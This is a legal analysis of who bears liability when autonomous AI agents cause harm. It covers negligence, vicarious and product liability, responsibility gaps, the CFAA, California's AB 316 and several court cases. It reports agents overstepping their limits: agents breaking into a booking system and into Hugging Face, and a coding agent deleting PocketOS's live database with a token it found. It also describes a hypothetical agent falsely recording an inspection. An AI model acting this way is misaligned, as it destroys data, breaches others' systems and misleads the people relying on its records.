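# Legal Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous AI Agents: Nondelegable Duty, Collective Knowledge and AI-Specific Liability

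## Who stands behind an AI agent, and how courts assign liability

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, without a person approving each step. Businesses use AI agents to answer customers, update records and handle routine requests. An AI agent owns nothing and a court cannot order it to pay, so anyone it harms has to find a person or company to sue. There are usually several possible defendants, because one company trains the underlying AI model, another turns it into a product, a third deploys the product, and someone gives it a task, and each of them can blame the others or the agent itself.

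Large organisations raised much the same problem long before AI, because they act through contractors and through employees who each see a small part of the whole. Courts have dealt with it partly through two doctrines. Under the doctrine of nondelegable duty, a company may delegate a job but stays liable if the person who does it is careless. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court treats the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. It is an open question whether either doctrine can settle who is liable for the acts of an AI agent, and whether it would do so better than ordinary liability law or the AI statutes legislators have proposed.

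Judges have had few chances to decide who is liable for an AI agent's actions. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is a project to draft principles that courts could use. When the institute announced it in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who helps to lead it, said that there was not yet enough case law to restate. He said that one of the hard questions was how to divide responsibility along AI's "multi-layered supply chain".

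### From developer to outsider

The developer chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, and decides what to tell customers about the model's weaknesses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents and found that nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A flaw in one model can therefore affect many companies' products.

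The integrator builds a product on the developer's model by adding tools, instructions and permissions. It decides which records the AI agent can change, which outside systems it can reach, and when it must wait for a person's approval. Some of the coding agents in the index ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands. Several browser agents stop only for risky steps such as logins and payments, while Perplexity's Comet browser acts without stopping for approval once the user has sent a request.

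The deployer is the business that uses the AI agent in its own operations. It decides which buildings, customers or files the AI agent deals with, and whether an employee checks the results. The user gives the AI agent its task, and may be the deployer's employee or a private customer.

The last party is the outsider whom the AI agent injures. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this person the "recipient", someone who bears the effects of an action but had no hand in it. (They also call the integrator a "deployer", a word other authors may use differently.) Not every victim is an outsider. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who has some say over the risk because they chose a self-driving car with a hospital patient who has none because they do not know that the hospital is using AI.

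Developers, integrators and users each know different things, just as they control different things. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not where customers will use them, while users know the use but not the failures. Integrators adapt the model to the places where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Warnings often fail to reach others in the chain because a company may keep what it knows confidential or not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks appear only when two companies' components are used together. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. That is a reasonable worry about regulation, but it carries less weight in the law of compensation, where courts have long made employers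 pay for accidents that they did not foresee and could not have stopped at the time.

Developer, integrator, deployer and user are roles, and one company may fill several of them. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and hosts the virtual computer the agent uses. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets its customers configure them from templates. By default, a Breeze agent needs approval for its actions, but a customer can set it to start automatically and act without approval. A customer who does this is a deployer doing part of an integrator's job. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use Breeze, and that customers cannot inspect how the model behaves.

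Bargaining power can also affect who bears the legal risk. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents and liability, businesses at the lower end of the chain often carry an unfair share of this risk because they have little leverage in contract negotiations. Yet they may be badly placed to reduce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reproduces sensitive training data, which the developer can limit more reliably in the model than each integrator can in its own product.

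Srinivasan (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes longer chains, in which one AI agent splits a request into parts and passes them to other companies' AI agents, in a combination that no person chose. Often no log records what passed between the agents, so a victim may be unable to show which company's product went wrong.

### How courts decide who pays

In the United States, these disputes fall mostly under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. Tort law is largely state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of it. Lawyers in this field also use "agent" to mean a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal. Such a person is a legal agent, a term that does not cover software.

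Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person who sues) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection between the two is direct enough to justify making the defendant pay. The second requirement usually depends on foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

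What counts as reasonable care depends on industry standards, research and official guidance, which are still new for AI agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts which see AI as socially useful will not hold its makers liable without fault. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that AI's opacity need not prevent such proof, because a court can infer fault from the event itself, such as a self-driving car running a red light. The inference works best when one company stands behind the car. When three companies stand behind an AI agent, the event may show that something went wrong but not whose carelessness caused it.

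Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the developer, integrator and deployer can blame one another.

Vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's wrong because of a relationship, most often employment. If an employee on company business carelessly crashes a company car, the employer is liable even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a teaching text, separates this from a claim that the employer was itself negligent in hiring or supervision, which the plaintiff would have to prove. The employee must also have acted within the scope of the job. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), a technician molested a patient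 while pretending to perform an ultrasound examination, and the Supreme Court of California held that the hospital was not vicariously liable.

A business that hires an independent contractor, who agrees to produce a result and controls how to do the work, is generally not liable to third parties for the contractor's negligence. The same court explained in *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993) that this is because the hirer has no right to control how the work is done. Iowa's Supreme Court quoted a standard statement of the rule in its *Van Fossen* opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), and that version also protects the hirer against claims over the contractor's employees. Nondelegable duty is one of the exceptions to the rule.

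The contractor rule matters here because a business that buys a finished AI agent resembles a hirer in one respect: another company decided how the work gets done. But a hirer can still be liable for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this to AI agents and argues that a business may be negligent if it selects one without reasonable checks or fails to supervise it afterwards.

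Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and, more often, to defective products. A person injured by a product must show that a commercial seller sold it, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can. The plaintiff may sue anyone in the supply chain, which would help a person harmed by an AI agent. But Gabison and Xian point to two difficulties. First, software has features of both a product and a service, and courts usually apply negligence to harm from a service. Second, when a plaintiff challenges a product's design, courts often ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

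Some wrongs require a guilty state of mind. Battery requires an intentional harmful or offensive contact, and fraud requires a defendant who knew that a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Lawyers call the required knowledge, intent or recklessness scienter. A defendant who meant to do harm is also more likely to owe punitive damages on top of compensation. A company has no mind, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. This step is called attribution, and it is difficult when different people know different parts of the relevant facts.

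### A landlord, a boiler and a false record

A hypothetical case illustrates these rules. A landlord deploys an AI maintenance agent that it bought from an integrator and that runs on a developer's model. The building manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of repair reports. The agent closes a carbon monoxide report as a duplicate and records an inspection that never took place. Carbon monoxide then poisons a tenant, who suffers a $2 million loss.

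| Party | Role | What it controlled | What its people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Developer | Training and testing | The model had recorded unfinished work as done in tests |
| Software company | Integrator | Tools, permissions and approval steps | It had switched off a confirmation step |
| Landlord | Deployer | The building and the AI agent's place in its operations | The boiler was overdue for service |
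| Building manager | User | The task | There was a backlog to clear |

No one knew all three of the facts that mattered: the model's habit, the missing confirmation step and the state of the boiler.

The tenant's simplest claim is that the landlord was negligent in leaving the boiler unserviced, and that might be enough for a court. The landlord would answer that late servicing seldom leads to poisoning and that its records showed an inspection. The integrator would say that the landlord was free to check the AI agent's work. The developer would say that it could not foresee its model handling reports of gas in a block of flats. A jury could accept any one of these answers and reject the others. How much the tenant collects would then depend partly on whether the court allows a victim to recover the whole loss from any one liable party.

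A claim that depends on knowledge is harder to prove. The inspection record was false, but the testers had never heard of the building, and nobody on the landlord's staff knew the inspection was made up. Together, the three facts would have alarmed anyone. But they were spread across three companies, and the collective knowledge doctrine combines only what the employees of one company know.

In the no-fault variant, no human was careless. The developer tested its model properly and saw no false records, the integrator kept every reasonable safeguard, and the landlord serviced the boiler on time. The AI agent still closes the report and invents the inspection, and the tenant suffers the same loss. Negligence fails against everyone, and there is no careless employee for whom an employer could be vicariously liable. It is uncertain how often this would happen. Herbosch thinks tort law can handle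 AI agents with targeted adjustments, because in most respects they resemble the products that courts already know. Current practice suggests that many victims would find some carelessness if they could look for it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. They found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 products. A company that publishes nothing may still have tested thoroughly, but a plaintiff would need its internal records to find out.

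In the outside-company variant, the AI agent damages the computers of a company that has no tie to the landlord, the integrator or the developer. The company has no lease or contract to rely on, so it must persuade a court that one of them owed it a duty of care. Courts are more willing to hear negligence claims for property damage, such as the damage to the computers, than for lost revenue alone.

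Incidents of this kind have already happened. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A far larger incident followed in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether laws made for humans can deal with breaches by AI agents after they happen. The case will only partly test how courts assign liability along the supply chain, because OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents, whereas the outside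 company in the landlord example would face three defendants who could each blame the other two.

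## What a responsibility gap is, and whether autonomy creates one

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one is liable, although it seems that someone should be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate about AI with his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*, which is about neural networks and other learning programs that change their own rules as they run. He argued that if society wanted such machines, it would have to accept some harms for which no one is responsible.

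### Matthias's argument

Matthias started from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine have neither foresight nor control, because the maker does not write the rules the machine ends up following and the operator cannot predict what it will do with them. Since a machine is not a fit target for blame or a lawsuit, he concluded that no one is responsible.

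Matthias's opening condition is sound for moral blame, but much of the law of compensation, including vicarious and strict liability, does not require it. He meant his conclusion to cover legal liability as well as blame, and it goes too far for legal liability. The conclusion is stronger for wrongs that depend on foresight or intent, such as negligence and fraud. Even negligence requires less than he did, because the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not what the defendant actually foresaw.

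Scholars disagree more about whether makers and operators lack foresight and control. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, names nine legal scholars who reason roughly as Matthias did. One of them, Yavar Bathaee, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's builders cannot. Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from the builders' choices. Developers use very large neural networks because these perform better than models whose workings people can follow, such as simple decision trees. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices", a term from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, and thinks it unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they built in.

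This argument oversimplifies the engineering a little. Nobody knows how to make a decision tree handle a landlord's repair reports the way an AI agent does, so the choice is often between an unpredictable agent and none at all. But a company still chooses whether to release the agent, how much to test it, what it can access and when it must wait for human approval. Even if a developer cannot foresee a particular act, it can usually foresee that its model will sometimes do something nobody wanted. Matthias treated control over a single act and control over a risk as the same thing, but accident law is mostly about risk.

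Matthias also concluded too quickly that if no individual is responsible, no one is. In the landlord example, people at three companies each knew one of the facts that mattered. Matthias was looking for one person who knew all the relevant facts, but a large organisation may never have such a person, with or without AI. Courts have sometimes held the organisation liable anyway, including through nondelegable duty and collective knowledge.

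### Four gaps under one name

Lawyers and philosophers use the phrase for at least four situations, which the landlord example helps to separate.

| Gap | What is missing | Where it appears in the landlord example |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault gap | Anyone who was careless | The no-fault variant: all three companies took reasonable care and the tenant still suffers the $2 million loss |
| Proof gap | Evidence of who was careless, or that the carelessness caused the harm | The original case: the tenant needs the developer's test results and the integrator's settings |
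| Intent gap | A human with the state of mind that the wrong requires | The original case, if the tenant sues for fraud over the false inspection record; the outside-company variant, if the company sues under a hacking law |
| Payment gap | Money | No version as told; any version, if the only liable party is a small integrator with no assets or insurance |

Matthias described only the no-fault gap. Better logs would narrow the proof gap, but where no one was at fault, they would only be evidence that everyone took care. The payment gap has little to do with autonomy, since the victims of an uninsured delivery firm can also go uncompensated.

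The intent gap is partly deliberate, because legislators and judges limit liability for fraud and computer crime to people who mean to do wrong, or who at least know or disregard the truth. A tenant who cannot prove fraud may still recover the full $2 million for negligence and lose only the chance of punitive damages, but the gap becomes serious if the negligence claim also fails.

### Must anyone foresee the exact act?

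Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the difficulty for tort law as a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. In a negligence case, whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically it is described. The developer's lawyers will argue that nobody could have predicted that a language model would take a carbon monoxide report for a duplicate and then make up an inspection. The tenant's lawyers will describe the same events more generally, arguing that an AI agent that marks unfinished work as done will sooner or later hide a dangerous defect. Both descriptions are accurate, and American courts have no single rule for choosing between them.

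Abungu explains that foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence case. One is when a jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and here most courts do not require that the exact injury was foreseeable. In an example Abungu takes from Jonathan Cardi, who surveyed the case law of every state, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they created the same range of risks.

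The jury also decides whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. Courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can still fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and states disagree about how foreseeability affects that decision. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider it. Most others do, and most courts look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently ask whether the conduct created some general range of harm. Where courts look at the particular injury or risk, a developer may win before the case reaches a jury. Abungu imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that no one could have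 anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Abungu thinks the argument could succeed in states such as New York.

Abungu's remedy is for judges to treat a category of harm as foreseeable when they decide whether a developer owed a duty. The category would include any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's autonomous AI agent (misalignment means the agent pursues something its makers did not intend). The developer could still argue to the jury that it took care or that the harm was too remote. Herbosch and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also think foreseeing the general kind of harm should be enough.

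This proposal would help the tenant, especially because the developer had already seen its model record unfinished work as done. It would not help the outside company, because Abungu limits it to personal injury, and it covers only claims against developers. Abungu may also worry too little about juries. A developer that loses the argument over duty can repeat it under causation by calling the agent's behaviour an unexpected chain of events, and different juries may reach different answers. In the no-fault variant, the proposal would not change the outcome, because the tenant would establish that the developer owed a duty of care but the developer would show that it had met that duty.

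### Hacking that no human intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it an offence to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Three further offences cover damage:

- knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
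- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness

Someone must therefore have intended either the access or the damage. The Act defines "person" to include companies, so a prosecutor can charge a company but must then find the intent somewhere inside it. In the outside-company variant, the building manager wanted a shorter list of repairs, and nobody at the landlord, the integrator or the developer meant to access or damage the other company's computers.

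*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a thought experiment that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, put to a Senate hearing in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. If "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack, he said, the result would read like an indictment that contains a confession. The comparison is powerful because courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer but have no settled rule for doing the same with software. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands for these attacks. The department's guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

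Some lawyers think the Act could reach further. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) relies on the Act's reckless-damage offence. It suggests that a company might be reckless if it turns off a model's safeguards, asks it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

Their two precedents do not remove that difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-copying program that spread without further direction from its author. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Both defendants meant to reach the machines, since Morris wrote his program to spread to other computers and Porsche sent the update. An AI company whose agent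 escapes from a test did not mean to reach the machines it enters. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, suggested to Johnson that repeated incidents may change the answer. The first company whose agents broke into someone's systems could plead ignorance, but Kajunju thinks that after several incidents the companies know what their products can do. That is a good argument that a company was careless, and perhaps that it was reckless. It is weaker proof of intent, because a company can know that something may happen and still want to prevent it.

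Victims can also sue for compensation under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same requirement. Congress barred claims under this provision for negligent software design. The outside company would have to bring its negligence claim under state law. Ohm thinks state negligence and product-liability law may offer a route, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

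Weil is more pessimistic, warning that an AI agent may act in ways that would make a person a criminal, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He made the remark to Bloomberg, and Stanciuc (2026) repeats it in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The warning is right about the hacking statute when no human intended the intrusion, but it is too broad as a description of all liability, because a careless company could still be liable in negligence. If everyone took reasonable care and the outside company's computers were still damaged, that company has no claim under either the statute or negligence law, and Weil's warning is accurate.

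### The case against an autonomy gap

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's legal technology centre, argue that the whole problem rests on a mistake about intent. In law, they say, intent has always been more than a report of what went on in someone's head. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies, which have no minds, and sometimes construct it to serve a purpose. Courts could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent. Gervais and Nay see no need to make the agent a legal person.

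They propose five factors for deciding when to do this, which *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A court would consider how far the agent went beyond what a human directed, whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. The landlord's agent would score high on at least the first factor, because nobody told it to invent an inspection.

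The theory explains why a defendant should not win merely by saying "the machine did it". It is less convincing on the intent gap, because a court that attributes intent to a company ordinarily starts with a human employee who had it. With an AI agent, the court would have to create the intent and then decide whether to attribute it to the developer, integrator, deployer or user, none of whom meant any harm. That is a bigger step than the analogy with companies suggests, and it is hardest to justify in a criminal case. No court has adopted the five factors as a test.

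At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, objected to treating AI agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that when somebody gives a tool an instruction and it obeys, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. These are an enforcement official's opinions and do not bind courts.

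In 2024, as Brinsa recounts, Ferguson dissented from the commission's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His comparison of AI to a tool works well when a person gave the harmful instruction, but it is less helpful when an agent does something harmful after receiving a harmless instruction.

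California has made part of this view law by banning the autonomy defence in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. The governor signed the bill, AB 316, on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's official analysis, *AB 316* (2025), gives the example of a software company that skips recommended safety checks on a navigation system for self-driving cars. The system misreads an unmarked road closure and speeds up, severely injuring a pedestrian. Tort law sometimes excuses a careless defendant when an independent event intervenes, and the company might have argued that the system's decision to accelerate was such an event. AB 316 bars that argument, which no court had ruled on when the legislature acted.

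The company keeps its other defences. It can argue that proper tests would not have prevented the crash (causation), that nobody could have foreseen such a closure, or that someone else shares the blame (comparative fault), such as a carmaker that left out a manual override. A law that preserves all these defences is hard to describe as strict liability, and Lee and colleagues read it as creating none. TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability.

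A better criticism is that AB 316 may change little. It bars a developer from arguing that its AI agent acted on its own, but the developer can still argue that no one could have foreseen what the agent did. In many trials the same evidence will support both arguments, and judges will have to decide when a foreseeability defence is really the barred one. The law does not help the tenant in the no-fault variant, where no one was careless, because it removes a defence but the tenant would still have to prove carelessness.

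### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database in late April 2026. Brinsa reports that a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It set out to fix the problem without asking. In a file that had nothing to do with the task, it found a token (a kind of digital key) that worked on the cloud platform PocketOS used. With that token, the agent deleted a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also erased the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

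PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards wrote a confession listing the ones it had broken. The case does not fit Ferguson's account of systems that turn out to have followed their instructions. But as Brinsa points out, the agent never exceeded the access people had given it.

Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the deployer. The cloud provider played none of these roles, although it ran the platform that carried out the deletion. Each company could point to a different decision:

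| Company | What others could say against it | What it could say in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model ignored written safety rules | It did not choose the model's tools or leave the token in a file |
| Cursor | Its agent deleted data without stopping for approval | PocketOS controlled which files and keys the agent could find |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token within the agent's reach and kept its backups too close to the data | It had told the agent what not to do |
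| Cloud provider | It required no second step before a deletion | The request came with a valid token |

If a car rental business lost its bookings and sued, the case would not look like a no-fault gap, because several human decisions made the deletion possible. The business would have to prove which of those decisions were careless and caused its loss. Whether the loss was foreseeable would again depend on how the event was described. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent with a login problem would search an unrelated file for a key and delete a database, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent able to delete live data might one day do so. If PocketOS sued, the defendants would argue that it was partly to blame for its own loss.

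In a California court, AB 316 would bar Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS from raising the autonomy defence. The cloud provider might still be able to raise it, because on these facts it did not develop, modify or use the AI and only accepted a valid token.

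## Treating an AI agent as a company's representative or as a product

A person harmed by an AI agent has two obvious parties to sue under existing law. The business that deployed the agent may be liable for the agent's actions, much as it is for its website or its staff. The companies that built the agent may be liable for selling a defective product. Courts have started to hear both kinds of claim, but most concern chatbots and screening software rather than AI agents that act in the world.

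### Software as an instrument

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarizes American agency law, and judges often follow it. Under one of its comments, only a person who can hold rights and owe duties can be a legal agent, so a computer program cannot. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other equipment had failed.

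For promises and statements, treating an AI agent as the company's instrument tends to favour outsiders. A company can sometimes get out of a deal by showing that the employee who made it had no authority to do so. That is harder with an instrument, because there is no second person whose authority could be limited. Under this rule, an email that a landlord's AI agent sends to a tenant counts as an email from the landlord.

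The rule favours the deployer when an accident happens, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody else and an instrument cannot commit one. A careful business whose ladder collapses onto a passer-by generally pays no damages unless someone was at fault, and the landlord in the no-fault variant is in much the same position.

The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* contrasts an AI agent that goes outside its intended limits with a human agent who exceeds their instructions. The human agent's principal may still be bound if its own conduct made an outsider think the agent had permission, and the outsider can also sue the agent personally. With an AI agent, there is nobody else to sue. According to Venable, American courts have not squarely decided whether a company is legally responsible when its AI agent goes outside those limits.

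A user's instruction may make an AI agent's visit to another company's system the user's own act, but it does not give the user a right to enter that system. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, the court treated Amazon's ban on automated access as decisive at an early stage of the case, even where a customer had told the agent to visit Amazon. A landlord whose AI agent enters another company's computers could not defend itself by saying it had approved the agent's work.

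### A refund and a false accusation

The best-known decision on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and was refused. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

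Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

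Commentators have read more into the case than it can support. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security writer Schneier attributes the "separate legal entity" argument to the airline, but Rivers used those words to describe where the airline's argument led. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. Rivers therefore did not hold that a company is liable for everything its chatbot writes. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not say what it should have done. The airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. A defendant with good test records might do better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), Steve Hedley, a law professor at University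 College Cork, described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

The duty of care in *Moffatt* came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. A tenant has a similar relationship with a landlord. If the landlord's AI agent had told the tenant that the boiler had passed its inspection, and the tenant had stayed in the flat because of that, *Moffatt* would be a useful precedent. In the original example, though, the false entry was in the landlord's own records, and the tenant never saw it, so the tenant could not have relied on it.

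German courts have also considered statements about people who had no such relationship. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" produced an AI-written summary that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. The summary also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. The first source cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still returned similar text.

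Google argued that it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, so it could be liable only after somebody notified it of an obvious violation. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected these arguments and ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges reasoned that the summary was Google's own statement because the system had weighed the sources, arranged them in its own words and added claims that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

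Earlier German rulings had protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich Regional Court I saw no such need for AI summaries, since a list of links already lets people find what they want. It also noted that the websites behind the summary had never made the false claims, so the publisher could not sue them. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, people in the publisher's position would have no adequate remedy against anyone. This is a responsibility-gap argument, and the court closed the gap by attributing the AI's words to Google.

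Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law distinguishes between direct interferers, who cause a violation themselves, and indirect interferers, who contribute to someone else's. Search engines had counted as indirect interferers, but a Munich court classified Google as a direct one. In his view, courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under other branches of law. The Hamm decision can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

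His description of this as convergence was slightly premature. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, a regional court in Berlin ruled on a perfume group's case over AI-generated search results about imitation scents. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, reports that the court refused to treat the summaries as the search engine's own commercial communication. It thought that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The claims were for trade mark infringement and unfair competition, so the two decisions can stand together, but the judges clearly disagreed about how readers understand AI summaries.

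The Munich decision is also a preliminary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to MediaLaws' *The Munich Ruling on Google AI Overviews*. German courts grant such injunctions without proof of fault, but a tenant who wants $2 million would have to claim damages, which ordinarily requires proof of fault. Google was also the system's developer, integrator and deployer, so the court could easily find that nobody else had any influence over it. The landlord, by contrast, could truthfully say that two other companies had more influence over its AI agent than it did.

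### A vendor as the employers' legal agent

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley sued a software vendor instead of the employers that used its product. Workday sells software for screening job applicants, and Mobley alleges that its tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. One rejection reached him at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

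Workday would not have been Mobley's employer, so he had to explain why employment law applied to it. *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, by the law firm Duane Morris, lists his three theories: that Workday was an employment agency, the employers' legal agent, or an indirect employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory but let the case continue on the legal agent theory.

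She began with the federal discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that she also relied on *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), under which a legal agent can be independently liable if an employer has delegated to it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers let its tools reject applicants. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that much depended on how automated the tools were and how much of the decision the employers had handed over. An employer that merely sorted applicants with a spreadsheet would not make the spreadsheet's maker its legal agent.

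The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, and its software is an instrument. *Mobley* is therefore consistent with the Restatement, although headlines about "AI as an agent" can suggest otherwise. The theory adds Workday as a defendant, but employers still cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating hiring.

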